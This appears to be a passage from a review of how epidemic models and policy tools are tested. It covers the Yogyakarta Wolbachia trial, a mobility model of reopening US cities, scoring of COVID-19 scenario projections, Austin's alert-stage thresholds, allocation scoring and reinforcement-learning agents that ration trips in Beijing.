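A trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, dealt with both problems, although it involved no AI or forecasts. Adi Utarini and colleagues, who published the results in 2021, released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them much less able to transmit dengue and that they pass on to their offspring. The team divided a 26-square-kilometre area with about 310,000 people into 24 clusters and randomly chose 12 for the releases. The clusters had no buffer zones between them, but the team drew the boundaries along roads and rivers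 where it could, to slow the mosquitoes' movement between clusters. It also asked patients where they had spent time in the days before they fell ill, so that it could estimate their exposure to *Wolbachia* without relying on their address alone.

The team did not count every dengue case in the city. It recruited people with a fever at local clinics, tested them all for dengue, and compared where the positive and negative patients lived. The patients with other illnesses served as a control group, because they showed how readily people in each cluster went to a clinic. Of 2,905 patients from the *Wolbachia* clusters, 67 had dengue, compared with 318 of 3,401 from the other clusters. The ratio of the odds is

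$$\frac{67 / 2838}{318 / 3083} \approx 0.23,$$

which means that *Wolbachia* reduced dengue by about 77%. This was despite some spillover, which would have made the effect look smaller.

The same design could suit a warning system. An alert might make people more likely to see a doctor about a fever, which would raise recorded cases in the warned districts even if infections did not increase. Patients with other fevers would also come in more often, so comparing dengue patients with them would largely correct for this.

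The Yogyakarta trial had two advantages that a warning trial would lack. Its effect was about three times the best result the E-Dengue team hopes for, so the trial could detect it even after some dilution. *Wolbachia* also protects people all the time once it has spread through the local mosquitoes, whereas a warning helps only when an outbreak is coming. But the Yogyakarta approach to timing would suit a warning trial well. The researchers planned to continue until they had about 400 confirmed dengue cases, however long that took, and had 385 when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them after 27 months. A city testing a warning system could likewise commit to a number of outbreaks instead of a number of years, if it could find a funder willing to pay for a trial with no fixed end date.

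## Simulated reopening of ten US metropolitan areas during COVID-19

In May 2020, officials across the United States were deciding which businesses to reopen, and how far. They could not compare the options using forecasts, so they needed scenario projections. The best-known attempt to produce them for cities is a study by Serina Chang, Emma Pierson, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, published in *Nature* in November 2020. They simulated the first wave of COVID-19 in ten of the largest US metropolitan areas, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, then reran the simulation under different reopening rules.

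### From phone locations to infections

The data came from SafeGraph, a company that collects anonymised locations from mobile-phone apps. According to Stanford University's project website, *COVID-19 Mobility Network Modeling*, the data record how many people visited each restaurant, shop, gym or church each hour, and which neighbourhoods they came from. The ten areas had 98 million residents, 56,945 neighbourhoods and 552,758 places to visit.

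The team had to estimate how many people from each neighbourhood visited each place in each hour. It knew each place's hourly visitor count, roughly how many people in each neighbourhood stayed at home, and where each place's visitors usually lived. Iterative proportional fitting starts with the usual pattern of visits, scales it to match the visitor counts, scales it again to match the number of people out of the house, and repeats until the estimates match both sets of totals.

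Each neighbourhood has its own compartment model, with an extra group for people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. Every hour, the model sends residents out to places and works out how many of them get infected there. Chang, Wilson and colleagues, in *Supporting COVID-19 policy response with large-scale mobility-based modeling*, give the rule in a 2021 extension of the model to three metropolitan areas in and around Virginia. Leaving out a factor for masks, which the extension added, the chance that a susceptible visitor catches the virus in a given place and hour is

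$$\lambda = \psi\, d^2\, \frac{V}{a} \cdot \frac{I}{V} = \psi\, d^2\, \frac{I}{a}.$$

V is the number of visitors that hour, I is the number of them who are infectious, a is the floor area and d is the average length of a visit as a fraction of an hour. The constant ψ is the same for every place in a metropolitan area.

The number of visitors, V, cancels out, so one visitor's risk depends on the number of infectious people per square foot. But a busy hour also exposes more susceptible people. If the mix of visitors stays the same, infections at a place grow with the square of the number of visitors, so doubling the visitors quadruples the infections. This relationship explains much of what the model predicts about reopening.

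People can also catch the virus away from these places, mainly at home, at a base rate that rises with the share of their neighbours who are infectious. The team fitted only three numbers for each metropolitan area: ψ, the base rate, and the share of residents infected at the start of March. It chose the values that best matched the area's total case counts. It had no data on where people caught the virus, because contact tracers hadn't collected it on a large scale in those areas.

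### Occupancy caps in Chicago

In the Chicago simulation, 10% of places produced 85% of the infections that happened at places. Visitors to these places were packed closely together or stayed a long time. Across the ten areas, places accounted for 70% of all infections on average, so if Chicago was typical, that 10% produced about 60% of all its infections.

The team then simulated reopening Chicago on 1 May. Scientific American's *How to Stop Restaurants from Driving COVID Infections* gives the projections for the following month.

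| Rule from 1 May 2020 | Additional infections in the month |
|---|---|
| All places fully open | 3.3 million |
| All places open, occupancy capped at 30% | 1.1 million |
| All places open, occupancy capped at 20% | About 650,000 |
| Only restaurants reopened, fully | Nearly 600,000 |
| Only gyms reopened, fully | 149,000 |

The 20% cap prevented more than 80% of the infections but eliminated only 42% of visits, because it reduced crowding at the busiest hours. For example, a hypothetical restaurant that holds 100 people might have 80 visitors an hour for two hours and 15 an hour for the other eight, or 280 visits a day. A 20% cap limits the two busy hours to 20 visitors each, so the restaurant keeps 160 visits and loses 43%. Infections are proportional to the sum of the squared hourly visitor counts, which drops from 14,600 to 2,600, or by 82%. Turning away 43% of visitors in every hour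 would have reduced infections by only 67%.

Public Health Ontario's *Review of “Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening”* (2020) says that caps work by spreading the same number of visits over quieter times. But in the simulation from the study it reviews, people who can't get in don't come back later. If they did, the invented restaurant would have 20 visitors in each of its ten hours, and the cap would reduce visits by 29% and infections by 73%. Real customers might also go somewhere else that was just as crowded.

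The 80% reduction is also measured against an extreme scenario, full reopening, in which everyone returns to pre-pandemic habits at once with no extra precautions. In that scenario, about a third of the Chicago area is infected within a month. Many people would have stayed at home whatever the rules allowed, so a cap would probably have prevented fewer infections in practice.

Caps did slightly less for poorer residents, whose infections fell by about 76%, according to Public Health Ontario. Poorer neighbourhoods had more simulated infections to begin with, partly because residents reduced their trips less and partly because the places they visited were more crowded. Their average grocery store had 59% more hourly visitors per square foot, and visitors stayed 17% longer. With these figures, the formula gives 1.59 × 1.17², or 2.2, which matches the team's statement that a shopping trip was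 about twice as risky for poorer residents.

### What the team checked against real data

The model's case curves matched the official ones in the ten areas. The Stanford AI Lab reports that the model also predicted case counts in periods left out of the fitting. Three constants per area are too few to fit every rise and fall in the curve, so the good match suggests that changes in movement explained much of the change in cases. The model needs phone data for the weeks it is predicting, so this was not a forecast.

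The differences by income are a second, weaker check. The team gave the model no information about income, yet it correctly predicted that poorer neighbourhoods would have more infections. But the model assumes that crowding spreads the virus, so, as *What's next* points out, the crowded shops are a hypothesis about why poorer people got infected more often. *Neighborhood socioeconomic inequality based on everyday mobility predicts COVID-19 infection* gives some independent support for the importance of movement. It used recorded cases from San Francisco, the Seattle area and Wisconsin, and found that a neighbourhood's cases depended more on the deprivation of the places connected to it by daily travel than on its own deprivation. This was an observational study, so other differences between the neighbourhoods could explain part of the link.

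Nobody checked where the infections happened. The epidemiologist Moritz Kraemer told Scientific American that this would take detailed contact-tracing data, and that German tracing had not found restaurants to be the main source of infection there. (Tracing can miss infections between strangers, which is what restaurants would mostly cause.)

The team could not check the projected effect of the caps against real outcomes. The model was fitted to data from March and April 2020, when no city was running all its businesses at 20% of capacity. The data also excluded children under 13, and the team did not specifically study schools or public transport.

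### How two models can fit one curve and disagree

A small example shows that a model can fit the case curve without being even roughly right about the policy.

Suppose a city's restaurants are half as busy as normal and the epidemic is steady at 1,000 new infections per round of transmission, so each infected person infects one other on average. In model A, an infected person infects an average of 0.8 people at home and 0.2 in restaurants. In model B, the averages are 0.2 at home and 0.8 in restaurants. Both models predict 1,000 new infections per round, so both fit the data perfectly.

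Now the city fully reopens its restaurants, and for simplicity infections there double. Each infected person then infects 1.2 people in model A and 1.8 in model B. In the fourth round, model A predicts about 2,100 new infections and model B about 10,500. An official might well reopen restaurants based on model A but would not based on model B.

Telling the two models apart requires data that include a change in restaurant visits, because the models differ only in what happens when visits change. More weeks of the same flat curve wouldn't help.

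This problem occurred in the Virginia extension. Chang and colleagues tried 1,050 combinations of the three fitted numbers and kept those with an error within 20% of the lowest. For Washington DC in spring 2020, when movement collapsed and then partly recovered, the accepted values of ψ ranged from about 3,050 to 6,200. For November and December 2020, when behaviour changed much less, they ranged from about 630 to 9,000. The later data therefore left the importance of places uncertain by a factor of about 14.

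The team also tried setting ψ to zero, so that closing every restaurant in the city would have no effect in the model. This version's error was nearly double the full model's in spring. In the later period it was only 21% higher according to the paper's table of errors, or 14% higher according to its text, which is close to the team's own standard for an acceptable fit.

Starting from the later period, the team projected that returning restaurants to 2019 levels in January 2021 would raise visits by 34% and new infections by 179%, whereas doing the same for essential shops would raise visits by 4% and infections by 8%. The 179% is an average over the accepted combinations, whose projections must differ widely. The team's dashboard for the Virginia Department of Health showed officials an interval around the projections, which is better than a single number.

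Data from spring 2020 constrain ψ more tightly, but people made fewer trips, wore masks and kept their distance in the same few weeks, much as in Hong Kong during SARS. The *Nature* model didn't include changes in mask-wearing, so its fitted values include any effect of masks. In the extension, removing masks from the spring model raised its error by 591%. People also reduced their contacts voluntarily before any order. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* identifies the choice of modelling approach as one of two main reasons why published estimates of the effects of restrictions vary so much, and examines how different approaches handle voluntary changes. A model that ignores these changes will attribute to government restrictions some reductions in contact that would have happened anyway.

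### Scoring projections after the fact

A projection for a rule that nobody adopted can't be scored directly, but many projections cover a range of assumptions, and actual conditions sometimes come close to one of them. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, one of the largest such efforts, has released nearly 1.8 million projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the hub's 14 public rounds from February 2021 to November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for states and the whole country, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios combining two pairs of assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

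The evaluators first checked the scenario assumptions, which came in pairs that the organisers had usually tried to choose so that the truth would fall between them. The evaluators could check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 of those had bracketed the truth for most of the period. They couldn't check the assumptions about restrictions on daily life, on which reopening projections depend, because they found no data on compliance and effectiveness that matched the scenarios closely enough.

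Next, if a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated came to cause more than half of US infections, they dropped the rest of that round, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Unanticipated variants passed that threshold an average of 22 weeks into a projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two if the data couldn't show which was closer. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

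Only then did they score the projections. The table gives the relative WIS of the hub's ensemble against two comparisons.

| Outcome | Compared with assuming no change from current levels | Compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The four-week forecasts outperformed the projections, but they used much newer data for most of the period. The projections also had an advantage, because the evaluators picked the best of the four scenarios afterwards, while a health department in 2021 didn't know which one matched its situation. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with around 40% for a typical individual model. The ensemble's median identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing, which is worse than guessing at random among "rising",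 "flat" and "falling".

Scenarios with accurate assumptions did not always produce accurate projections. The Delta scenarios assumed a range of transmissibility that included the true value, but the ensemble missed the timing and size of the wave. For the first Omicron wave, the ensemble was more accurate than even the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. If the evaluation method worked perfectly, the scenarios judged closest to reality would always have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with less accurate assumptions did as well or better, probably because errors in the assumptions and the models cancelled out.

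Decisions depend on comparing scenarios, and even a perfect score on the scenario that came true would not validate that comparison. Models A and B would both get perfect scores as long as the restaurants stayed half empty. Howerton and colleagues say they did not assess the contrast between having an intervention and not having one.

Howerton and Lessler recommend scoring only the plausible scenarios when nothing better is possible. One alternative they give is to rerun each model with the conditions that actually occurred in each place and check how its error varies with those conditions. If a model's predictions are accurate where few people got vaccinated and 30% too low where many did, it probably has the effect of vaccination wrong. Modellers should otherwise leave their models unchanged, though those who know the outcome will be tempted to improve them. To test the effect of occupancy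 caps this way, researchers would need many more than ten metropolitan areas that imposed caps of different strictness in the summer of 2020, along with data on how far businesses obeyed them.

*SL-BiLEM* (2026), which presents another model for evaluating policies, notes that the field still has no standard way to measure the quality of counterfactual estimates. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) describes AI agents that write epidemic simulators, and tests whether the simulators carry out a what-if scenario correctly. This test catches programming mistakes, but a simulator can pass it and still model the epidemic inaccurately.

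### Checks on arrival dates and on a real lockdown

Two models from 2026 did more than match a case curve. One used travel data to simulate how infections spread between Chinese cities and predict when an outbreak would first reach each city. Its developers reported correlations of 0.68 and 0.76 between predicted and actual arrival dates in tests on outbreaks that included Omicron in Shanghai and Delta in Nanjing. The model also identified where an outbreak had started better than a method based on distance. Arrival dates are a useful test because a model can match the national total while predicting spread to the wrong cities. But a correlation can be high even if every prediction is late by the same number of days. The travel data also came from years when China was suppressing every outbreak, so the test can't show what would have happened under looser rules.

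The other is the French model in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*. It is meant to predict how people would move after reopening, which the *Nature* study had to assume. A language model receives a French resident's pre-pandemic contact diary, along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which of those contacts the person would still have. These predictions determine who meets whom in a compartment model, which projects hospital admissions. The language model then receives the new admissions and makes predictions for the following week.

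To test the model, the researchers gave it the restrictions that France went on to impose, but not the admissions that followed, from 13 consecutive starting weeks in autumn 2020. The average error grew from 2.8% one week ahead to 21.7% four weeks ahead, and the 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. This is stronger evidence than a fit to past data, because France entered and left a lockdown during those weeks and the model had to predict the effects without data on them. When the researchers withheld the coming restrictions and the government then tightened the rules, the model's forecast of contacts four weeks ahead was 50% higher than its later estimate.

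The same study shows that a model can match total admissions even when its contact patterns are wrong. The researchers ran the epidemic model with people's pre-pandemic contacts throughout, scaling them all up or down together to fit the total. The result was within about 2% of the truth, but the model overestimated admissions of working-age adults by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%. A model that is wrong about which age groups meet would be a poor guide to whether to close schools.

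The test covers only one lockdown in one country, and the researchers ran it years after the event. They tried to hide the episode from the language model and got similar results when they named the epidemic, but they acknowledge that the model may have drawn on its training data. They also estimated that keeping the late-October rules would have led to 45.8% more admissions over four weeks, but say the successful test does not show that any such figure is accurate. French data would allow a more direct test, because in mid-October 2020 the government imposed a night-time curfew on Paris and eight other metropolitan areas before extending it elsewhere. The researchers could have the model project each city's epidemic with and without the curfew, then compare the predicted difference with the observed difference between cities that had the curfew and cities that didn't.

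## Austin's COVID-19 alert stages

Austin, Texas, used simulated epidemics to design a *threshold policy*, a rule that sets in advance the level of some measure that will trigger an action. In May 2020 the city began publishing five COVID-19 alert stages, each with its own advice on gatherings, dining and shopping, along with the number of hospital admissions that would move the city from one stage to the next. The stages stayed in use until at least January 2022.

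*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a task force of city leaders, hospital executives, health officials and scientists created the system. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who later helped start the live contest for local flu forecasts, directed the modelling at the University of Texas. The method used simulation and optimisation rather than a language model, but it did recommend when to tighten and relax restrictions.

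Austin based its alert stages on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in its metropolitan area, which had about 2.2 million people. Case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths occur weeks after infection. In *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022) found that admissions correlated at 0.94 with the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care units (ICUs) six days later, while case counts correlated at 0.68 at best.

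### How the team found the thresholds

Yang and colleagues built a compartment model of the Austin area with ten age and risk groups and four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red), which correspond to Stages 2 to 5 on the city's chart. They used Austin's hospital data for February to October 2020 to estimate the fixed amount by which each stage cut transmission. The basic reproduction number, R₀, was 2.29 in the blue stage, 1.87 in yellow, 1.45 in orange (no indoor dining) and 1.02 in red (a stay-home order).

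On each simulated day, the model calculates new infections and admissions, with some randomness, and updates the seven-day average of admissions. If the average has crossed a threshold and the current stage has lasted at least 14 days, the stage changes. The new stage alters transmission and, later, admissions.

The team wanted the thresholds that made restrictions as cheap as possible without overflowing the ICUs:

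$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_{s(t)}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\max_t ICU_t \le 331\big) \ge 0.95.$$

Here s(t) is the stage on day t, ICU is the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care, and 331 is the number of ICU beds that hospitals said they could provide for them. The daily penalty c is 1 in blue, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red. In effect, the search tests each candidate set of thresholds on the same 300 simulated epidemics, rejects any set for which patients exceed the available ICU beds in more than 15 epidemics, and picks the remaining set with the lowest penalty.

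For the year from 7 October 2020, the optimal thresholds were 10 admissions a day for entering yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The gap between orange and red is large because the optimization treated a day in red as ten times worse than a day in orange, so the best policy enters orange early and stays there to avoid red. The factor of ten is a judgement about how much worse a stay-home order is than closing indoor dining, and a city that judged differently would get different thresholds.

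### A simulated contest between rules

The team then ran this policy and four others through 300 new simulated epidemics.

| Rule | Trigger for the red stage | Median days in red | Runs that overflowed the ICUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for ICU beds | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised for ICU beds, yellow and red stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
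| Based on France's system | COVID-19 patients in 60% of ICU beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds led to more days in red and a much higher risk of overflow than the optimised ones. ICU occupancy is a late signal because when 60% of the beds are full, people infected in earlier weeks have yet to be admitted. Occupancy also falls slowly after the peak because ICU stays are long, which keeps the restrictions on.

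This is good evidence against occupancy as a trigger, but weaker evidence that Austin's numbers were better than Harvard's. The researchers tested the winning rule in the same simulator they had used to tune it. Testing on new random epidemics guards against a fluke in the first 300, but if the simulator was wrong about how well a stage works, all 600 were wrong in the same way. Counting only red days also makes a rule that relies on orange look better. On 1 January 2021, 15% of the runs under the optimised rule were in red and the rest were in orange.

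The Harvard comparison assumed that Austin would detect one infection in ten, so 25 reported cases per 100,000 meant about 5,500 infections a day in the area. Fox and colleagues later estimated that the area was detecting up to 70% of infections by December 2020. At that rate, the rule would have turned red at about 790 infections a day, and in practice it would probably have led to even more than 42 days of lockdown.

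### What the city did

The thresholds changed several times. In May 2020 the city set the trigger for Stage 4 at 20 admissions a day and for Stage 5 at 70. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of available ICU beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The median simulated epidemic under the optimised rule had peaked at 255 ICU patients, more than the new estimate. After the team recalculated, the city lowered the Stage 5 trigger to 50. According to Yang and colleagues, officials delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise, because they worried that an abrupt change would undermine public trust.

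These are the main moves between stages for which dates or admissions figures are available.

| Date | Move | Seven-day average of daily admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Up to Stage 4 | 20.6 (trigger 20) |
| July 2020 | None | Up to about 75 (trigger 70) |
| 19 November 2020 | Back up to Stage 4 | |
| 23 December 2020 | Up to Stage 5 | 50.1 two days earlier (trigger 50) |
| 9 February 2021 | Down to Stage 4 | |
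| 13 March 2021 | Down to Stage 3 | |
| August 2021 | Up to Stage 5 | 67 (trigger between 50 and 90) |
| January 2022 | Up to Stage 5 | 74 |

In the simulations the stage changes automatically, but in Austin the health authority, Mark Escott, decided when to change it. When the average passed 70 in July 2020, the mayor, Steve Adler, told KVUE, a local television station, that Escott would order Stage 5 "somewhere between 70 and 123". Part of that day's jump, from 64.6 to 74.8, was a correction, because hospitals had not been counting patients who tested positive after they were admitted (Austin Monitor, 2020). Fox and colleagues say that the city was in Stage 5 from 26 June to 26 July, but local reports contradict this. Community Impact (2020) reported that the county was still in Stage 4 on 13 July, and *Amidst COVID-19 Surge, Austin-Travis County Moves to Stage 5 Restrictions* (Sullivan,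 2020) described the December declaration of Stage 5 as the first.

Officials were also slow to relax. Community Impact (2021) reported that in October 2021 the average had dropped below the threshold for Stage 2, but the health department was waiting for a persistent trend, as it had done before. Waiting avoids switching back and forth between stages, which the simulated rule prevents with its 14-day minimum.

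The bigger departure from the model was that Austin's Stage 5 was less strict than the simulated red stage, which is a stay-home order. The governor's statewide orders allowed gyms and barbershops to stay open, and when Austin entered Stage 5 in December 2020, the city only encouraged restaurants to close their dining rooms. The epidemic's course also fits a weaker measure. The simulated red stage holds the reproduction number to 1.02 before accounting for immunity, so in a city where some people had already been infected, the number should have dropped below 1 almost at once. Fox and colleagues estimate that it probably stayed at or above 1 until 18 January, nearly four weeks after Austin declared Stage 5.

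ICU use peaked on 12 January 2021 at 190 patients, just under the 200 available beds. Yang and colleagues say that the shift to red prevented an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". They had no comparison that could show this. The summer 2020 surge reversed without a declared Stage 5, after a city mask order, the closing of bars across Texas and a statewide mask order, so the December wave might also have reversed without one. A single winter within capacity also can't confirm a 95% guarantee, since a rule with a much lower chance of keeping ICU use within capacity would often succeed for one winter.

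### How the hospital forecasts performed

The stages responded to current admissions, but from 29 May 2020 officials also had a public dashboard that projected the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital and in ICUs up to three weeks ahead. The projections were based on admissions data and mobile-phone locations. The city used these projections when it opened an overflow site in a convention centre in January 2021.

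In a retrospective test, Fox and colleagues found that the model's 95% intervals for ICU patients contained 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 87% three weeks ahead, which is fairly good. Its median forecasts had about the same average error as two simple statistical models, one of them a random walk starting from the latest count. The model did better than these during surges, when they failed to predict rapid growth or decline. But it tended to predict too many patients, especially at peaks, and in both the summer and winter waves it projected that the ICUs might fill up.

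In July 2020, Adler warned that hospitals were within two weeks of being overrun, but this did not happen. The forecasts may have been too high, or the warnings may have worked, as Adler believed. Austin's records are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and dengue warnings present the same problem.

*COVID-19 alert stages, healthcare projections and mortality patterns in Austin, Texas* (Arslan, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) estimated a 48% chance that ICUs would overflow if the city moved to Stage 2 on 7 April 2021, but a 3% chance if it waited until 28 April, because vaccination was moving quickly. The city moved to Stage 2 in May. The advice to wait was useful if the projections were right, but nobody can check the 48% estimate, because the city did not relax in early April.

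### Austin against other Texas cities

By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which contains Austin, had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. The figure was 120 in Houston's county, 143 in Dallas's, 162 in San Antonio's and 161 in Texas as a whole. Northwestern University (2021), where some of the modellers worked, publicised the fact that Austin had the lowest death rate of any large Texas city while using the alert system. Escott and Adler, who ran the system, co-wrote the paper by Yang and colleagues that reports the comparison.

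The gap is large, but these are raw rates, and Austin was already healthier. According to Axios' *Why Austinites live longer* (2021), a child born in Travis County could expect to live two to three years longer than one born in the counties of Houston, Dallas or San Antonio. The county's residents were also wealthier and better educated. Hospital care also differed, at least in the worst-hit parts of the state. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports an estimate that the Rio Grande Valley had about 10 intensive care doctors, compared with some 200 in San Francisco.

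Differences within Austin suggest how much social vulnerability could affect the comparison with Houston. The whole city had the same alert stages, but some ZIP codes had more than three times the death rate of others. Arslan and colleagues found that each 0.01 increase on a social vulnerability index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.1 more hospital deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, a difference of 0.43 would match the whole gap between Austin and Houston. The relationship across ZIP codes may not hold across counties, so this is not an estimate of the confounding, but social differences alone can clearly produce gaps this large.

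*Association of Social Vulnerability and COVID-19 Mortality Rates in Texas*, a study of all 254 Texas counties up to July 2022, however, found lower death rates in populous counties, including those of Austin and Dallas, despite their moderate to high vulnerability.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the Austin area spent the fewest days of any Texas region under a state order that restricted restaurants and elective surgery during the winter surge. The order applied when COVID-19 patients exceeded 15% of all hospital patients for seven consecutive days, so this measure has the same confounders as the death rate. A more informative test would compare transmission in the weeks after each stage change with transmission in similar cities whose admissions were rising as fast but whose advice had not changed.

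### Does a better forecast give a better decision?

The forecasts that lead a city to the best decisions may not be the ones with the lowest weighted interval score (WIS). Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, tested this for one decision, how to divide a fixed supply of beds, ventilators or other equipment among several places.

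Suppose there are K units to share. The allocation that minimises the expected shortage gives every place the same forecast probability of running out. Once the actual needs y are known, the evaluator compares them with the allocations x and subtracts the shortage that even perfect foresight could not have avoided:

$$\text{allocation score} = \sum_i \max(0,\ y_i - x_i) - \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i y_i - K\Big).$$

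The result is the number of units of need that a better split would have met. Zero is best.

In an invented example with two hospitals and 300 beds, North turns out to need 200 beds and South 100. Two forecasters give intervals of the same width for both hospitals. The 50% interval extends 15 beds either side of the median, and the 95% interval extends 45.

| | Median forecast, North / South | Beds sent, North / South | WIS at each hospital | Avoidable shortage |
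|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 220 / 120 | 200 / 100 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Forecast B | 220 / 80 | 220 / 80 | 9.9 | 20 |

Every median in both forecasts is 20 beds off, so their WIS is identical. Forecast A is too high in both places, and cutting both allocations by 20 to fit the supply gives the right split. Allocating by Forecast B leaves 20 beds empty in North and 20 patients in South without one.

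Something similar happened with real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states. Gerding and colleagues assumed a national supply of 15,000 units and used forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave. CU-select and JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had nearly the same average WIS (133 and 129), but the avoidable shortage was 669 units with CU-select and 1,540 with JHUAPL-SLPHospEns. JHUAPL-Bucky had a better WIS than either (102) and a shortage of 1,358. Following its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

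WIS and average shortage agreed better over 13 weeks. The same four models ranked highest on both, in a different order, and the hub's ensemble had the lowest average shortage, at 389. However, no individual model beat a split in proportion to population, which needs no forecast and had an average shortage of 464. A better WIS is therefore a reasonable guide to a better allocation over a season, but an unreliable one in a particular week. The test was hypothetical, assumed that each admission needed one unit, and covered states. A city dividing staff among its own hospitals would have noisier numbers.

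Austin's decision depended on whether city-wide admissions would cross a threshold. Overestimating every hospital's admissions by the same amount does no harm when dividing beds among them, but it could push the city-wide total over the threshold and bring in Stage 5 too early. With a trigger of 50, forecasting 30 admissions when the truth is 45 changes nothing, while the smaller error of forecasting 45 when the truth is 55 delays the response. No single score can rank forecasts for both uses, which supports Marshall and colleagues' proposal to score forecasts by the decision they inform.

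Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tried to judge hospital forecasts by more than their average error. Using COVID-19 data from 60 Pennsylvania counties, they checked whether one-week-ahead forecasts were consistently too high or too low, and whether they changed direction before or after actual hospitalizations did. In one method, a language model forecast next week's figure directly. In another, HybridARX, the language model predicted ICU beds, ventilator use and searches about loss of smell or taste, and a standard regression used those predictions to make the forecast.

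In the counties with the most patients, repeating the latest figure gave an average error of 17.9%, compared with 19.6% for the language model and 18.8% for HybridARX. Exponential smoothing, an old statistical method, had the lowest error there (15.5%), but its forecasts were 5.4% too low on average, a drawback when planning beds. The test was retrospective, and the language model's training text may have included accounts of these waves.

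Almost every method followed changes in demand about a week late. The data were 14-day averages, which respond slowly to changes, so the averaging may explain some of the delay. Between 9 and 23 June 2020, Austin's average rose from 11.3 admissions a day to 39.3, according to Community Impact (2020). A forecast running a week late would have shown about 21 on 23 June, barely over the Stage 4 trigger, when the city was already more than halfway to the Stage 5 trigger.

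## AI agents that recommend restrictions, tested inside simulators

Austin's modellers used a search to set three thresholds and wrote the rest of the policy themselves, whereas *reinforcement learning* leaves the whole policy to the search. A program called an agent takes actions in a simulated epidemic, receives a score after each one, and adjusts its choices to raise its total score. In the first year of COVID-19, researchers began using the method to design travel limits and lockdowns, and in 2026 several groups used language models as the agents. The scores for these policies come almost entirely from simulators.

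### Rationing trips in Beijing

Song, Zong and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Epidemic Control*, trained an agent to ration trips inside Beijing. They used a mobile operator's records of how 544,623 residents moved between 323 areas in January 2019, repeating that month 24 times to get two years of travel. The disease was hypothetical, with an R₀ of 2.1. Infected people spread it unnoticed until they developed symptoms and went into hospital or quarantine.

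- The *state* is what the agent can observe. Here it was the number of hospital patients and recovered people in each area, how those numbers were changing, the trips people wanted to make in the next four hours, and how much each area had already lost to restrictions.
- The *action* is what the agent can do. Every four hours it set a quota between 0 and 1 for trips between each pair of areas, which makes more than 100,000 quotas.
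- The *reward* is the score. In simplified notation, it was

$$\text{reward} = -\left[k\,e^{H/H_0} + \frac{1}{323}\sum_{i=1}^{323} e^{L_i/L_0}\, m_i\right].$$

H is the average number of hospital patients per area, mᵢ is the share of area i's usual trips that the agent blocks, and Lᵢ is the sum of the area's earlier losses, with recent ones counting more. The researchers chose the constants k, H₀ and L₀. Because of the exponentials, a full hospital or a long restriction of the same area adds a much larger penalty than a mild version of either.

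Early in training, the agent often followed a simple rule of locking down any area with patients, and it relied more on its own choices as it improved. If infections passed a set limit, the run ended and the agent received a large penalty.

The agent's recommendations depend largely on the constants. With an average of three patients per area, the infection term is about 20k if H₀ is 1, 2.7k if H₀ is 3, and 1.3k if H₀ is 10. The table compares the resulting policies with simpler rules, all starting 20 days after the first patient.

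| Policy | Trips kept | Residents infected |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 63% |
| Same quota everywhere, 20% | 20% | 52% |
| Same quota everywhere, 15% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Lock down areas with patients, for about a week | 57% | 62% |
| Lock down areas until they have no patients | 0% | 0.3% |
| Agent, H₀ = 1 | 38% | 0.6% |
| Agent, H₀ = 3 | 76% | 1.1% |
| Agent, H₀ = 10 | 90% | 13% |

Song and colleagues' headline result comes from the agent with H₀ = 3. Raising H₀ to 10 allows another 14% of trips but infects about 12 times as many people. They interpret H₀ as a city's hospital capacity, but capacity alone wouldn't determine which value to choose. Even with H₀ = 10, demand peaked at 3.8 patients per 1,000 residents, below China's roughly 4.2 hospital beds per 1,000. The choice depends on how many infections a city would accept to avoid blocking a trip, which can't be determined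 from phone data.

The agent scored better than every rule in the table on trips and infections combined, but the rules were crude. A threshold rule tuned in the same simulator, as Austin's was, would have been harder to outperform.

Blocked trips also serve as a proxy for economic loss, so a commute to a factory counts the same as a walk in a park. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for disease control, describes a study that used retail sales instead, assuming that movement promotes spending.

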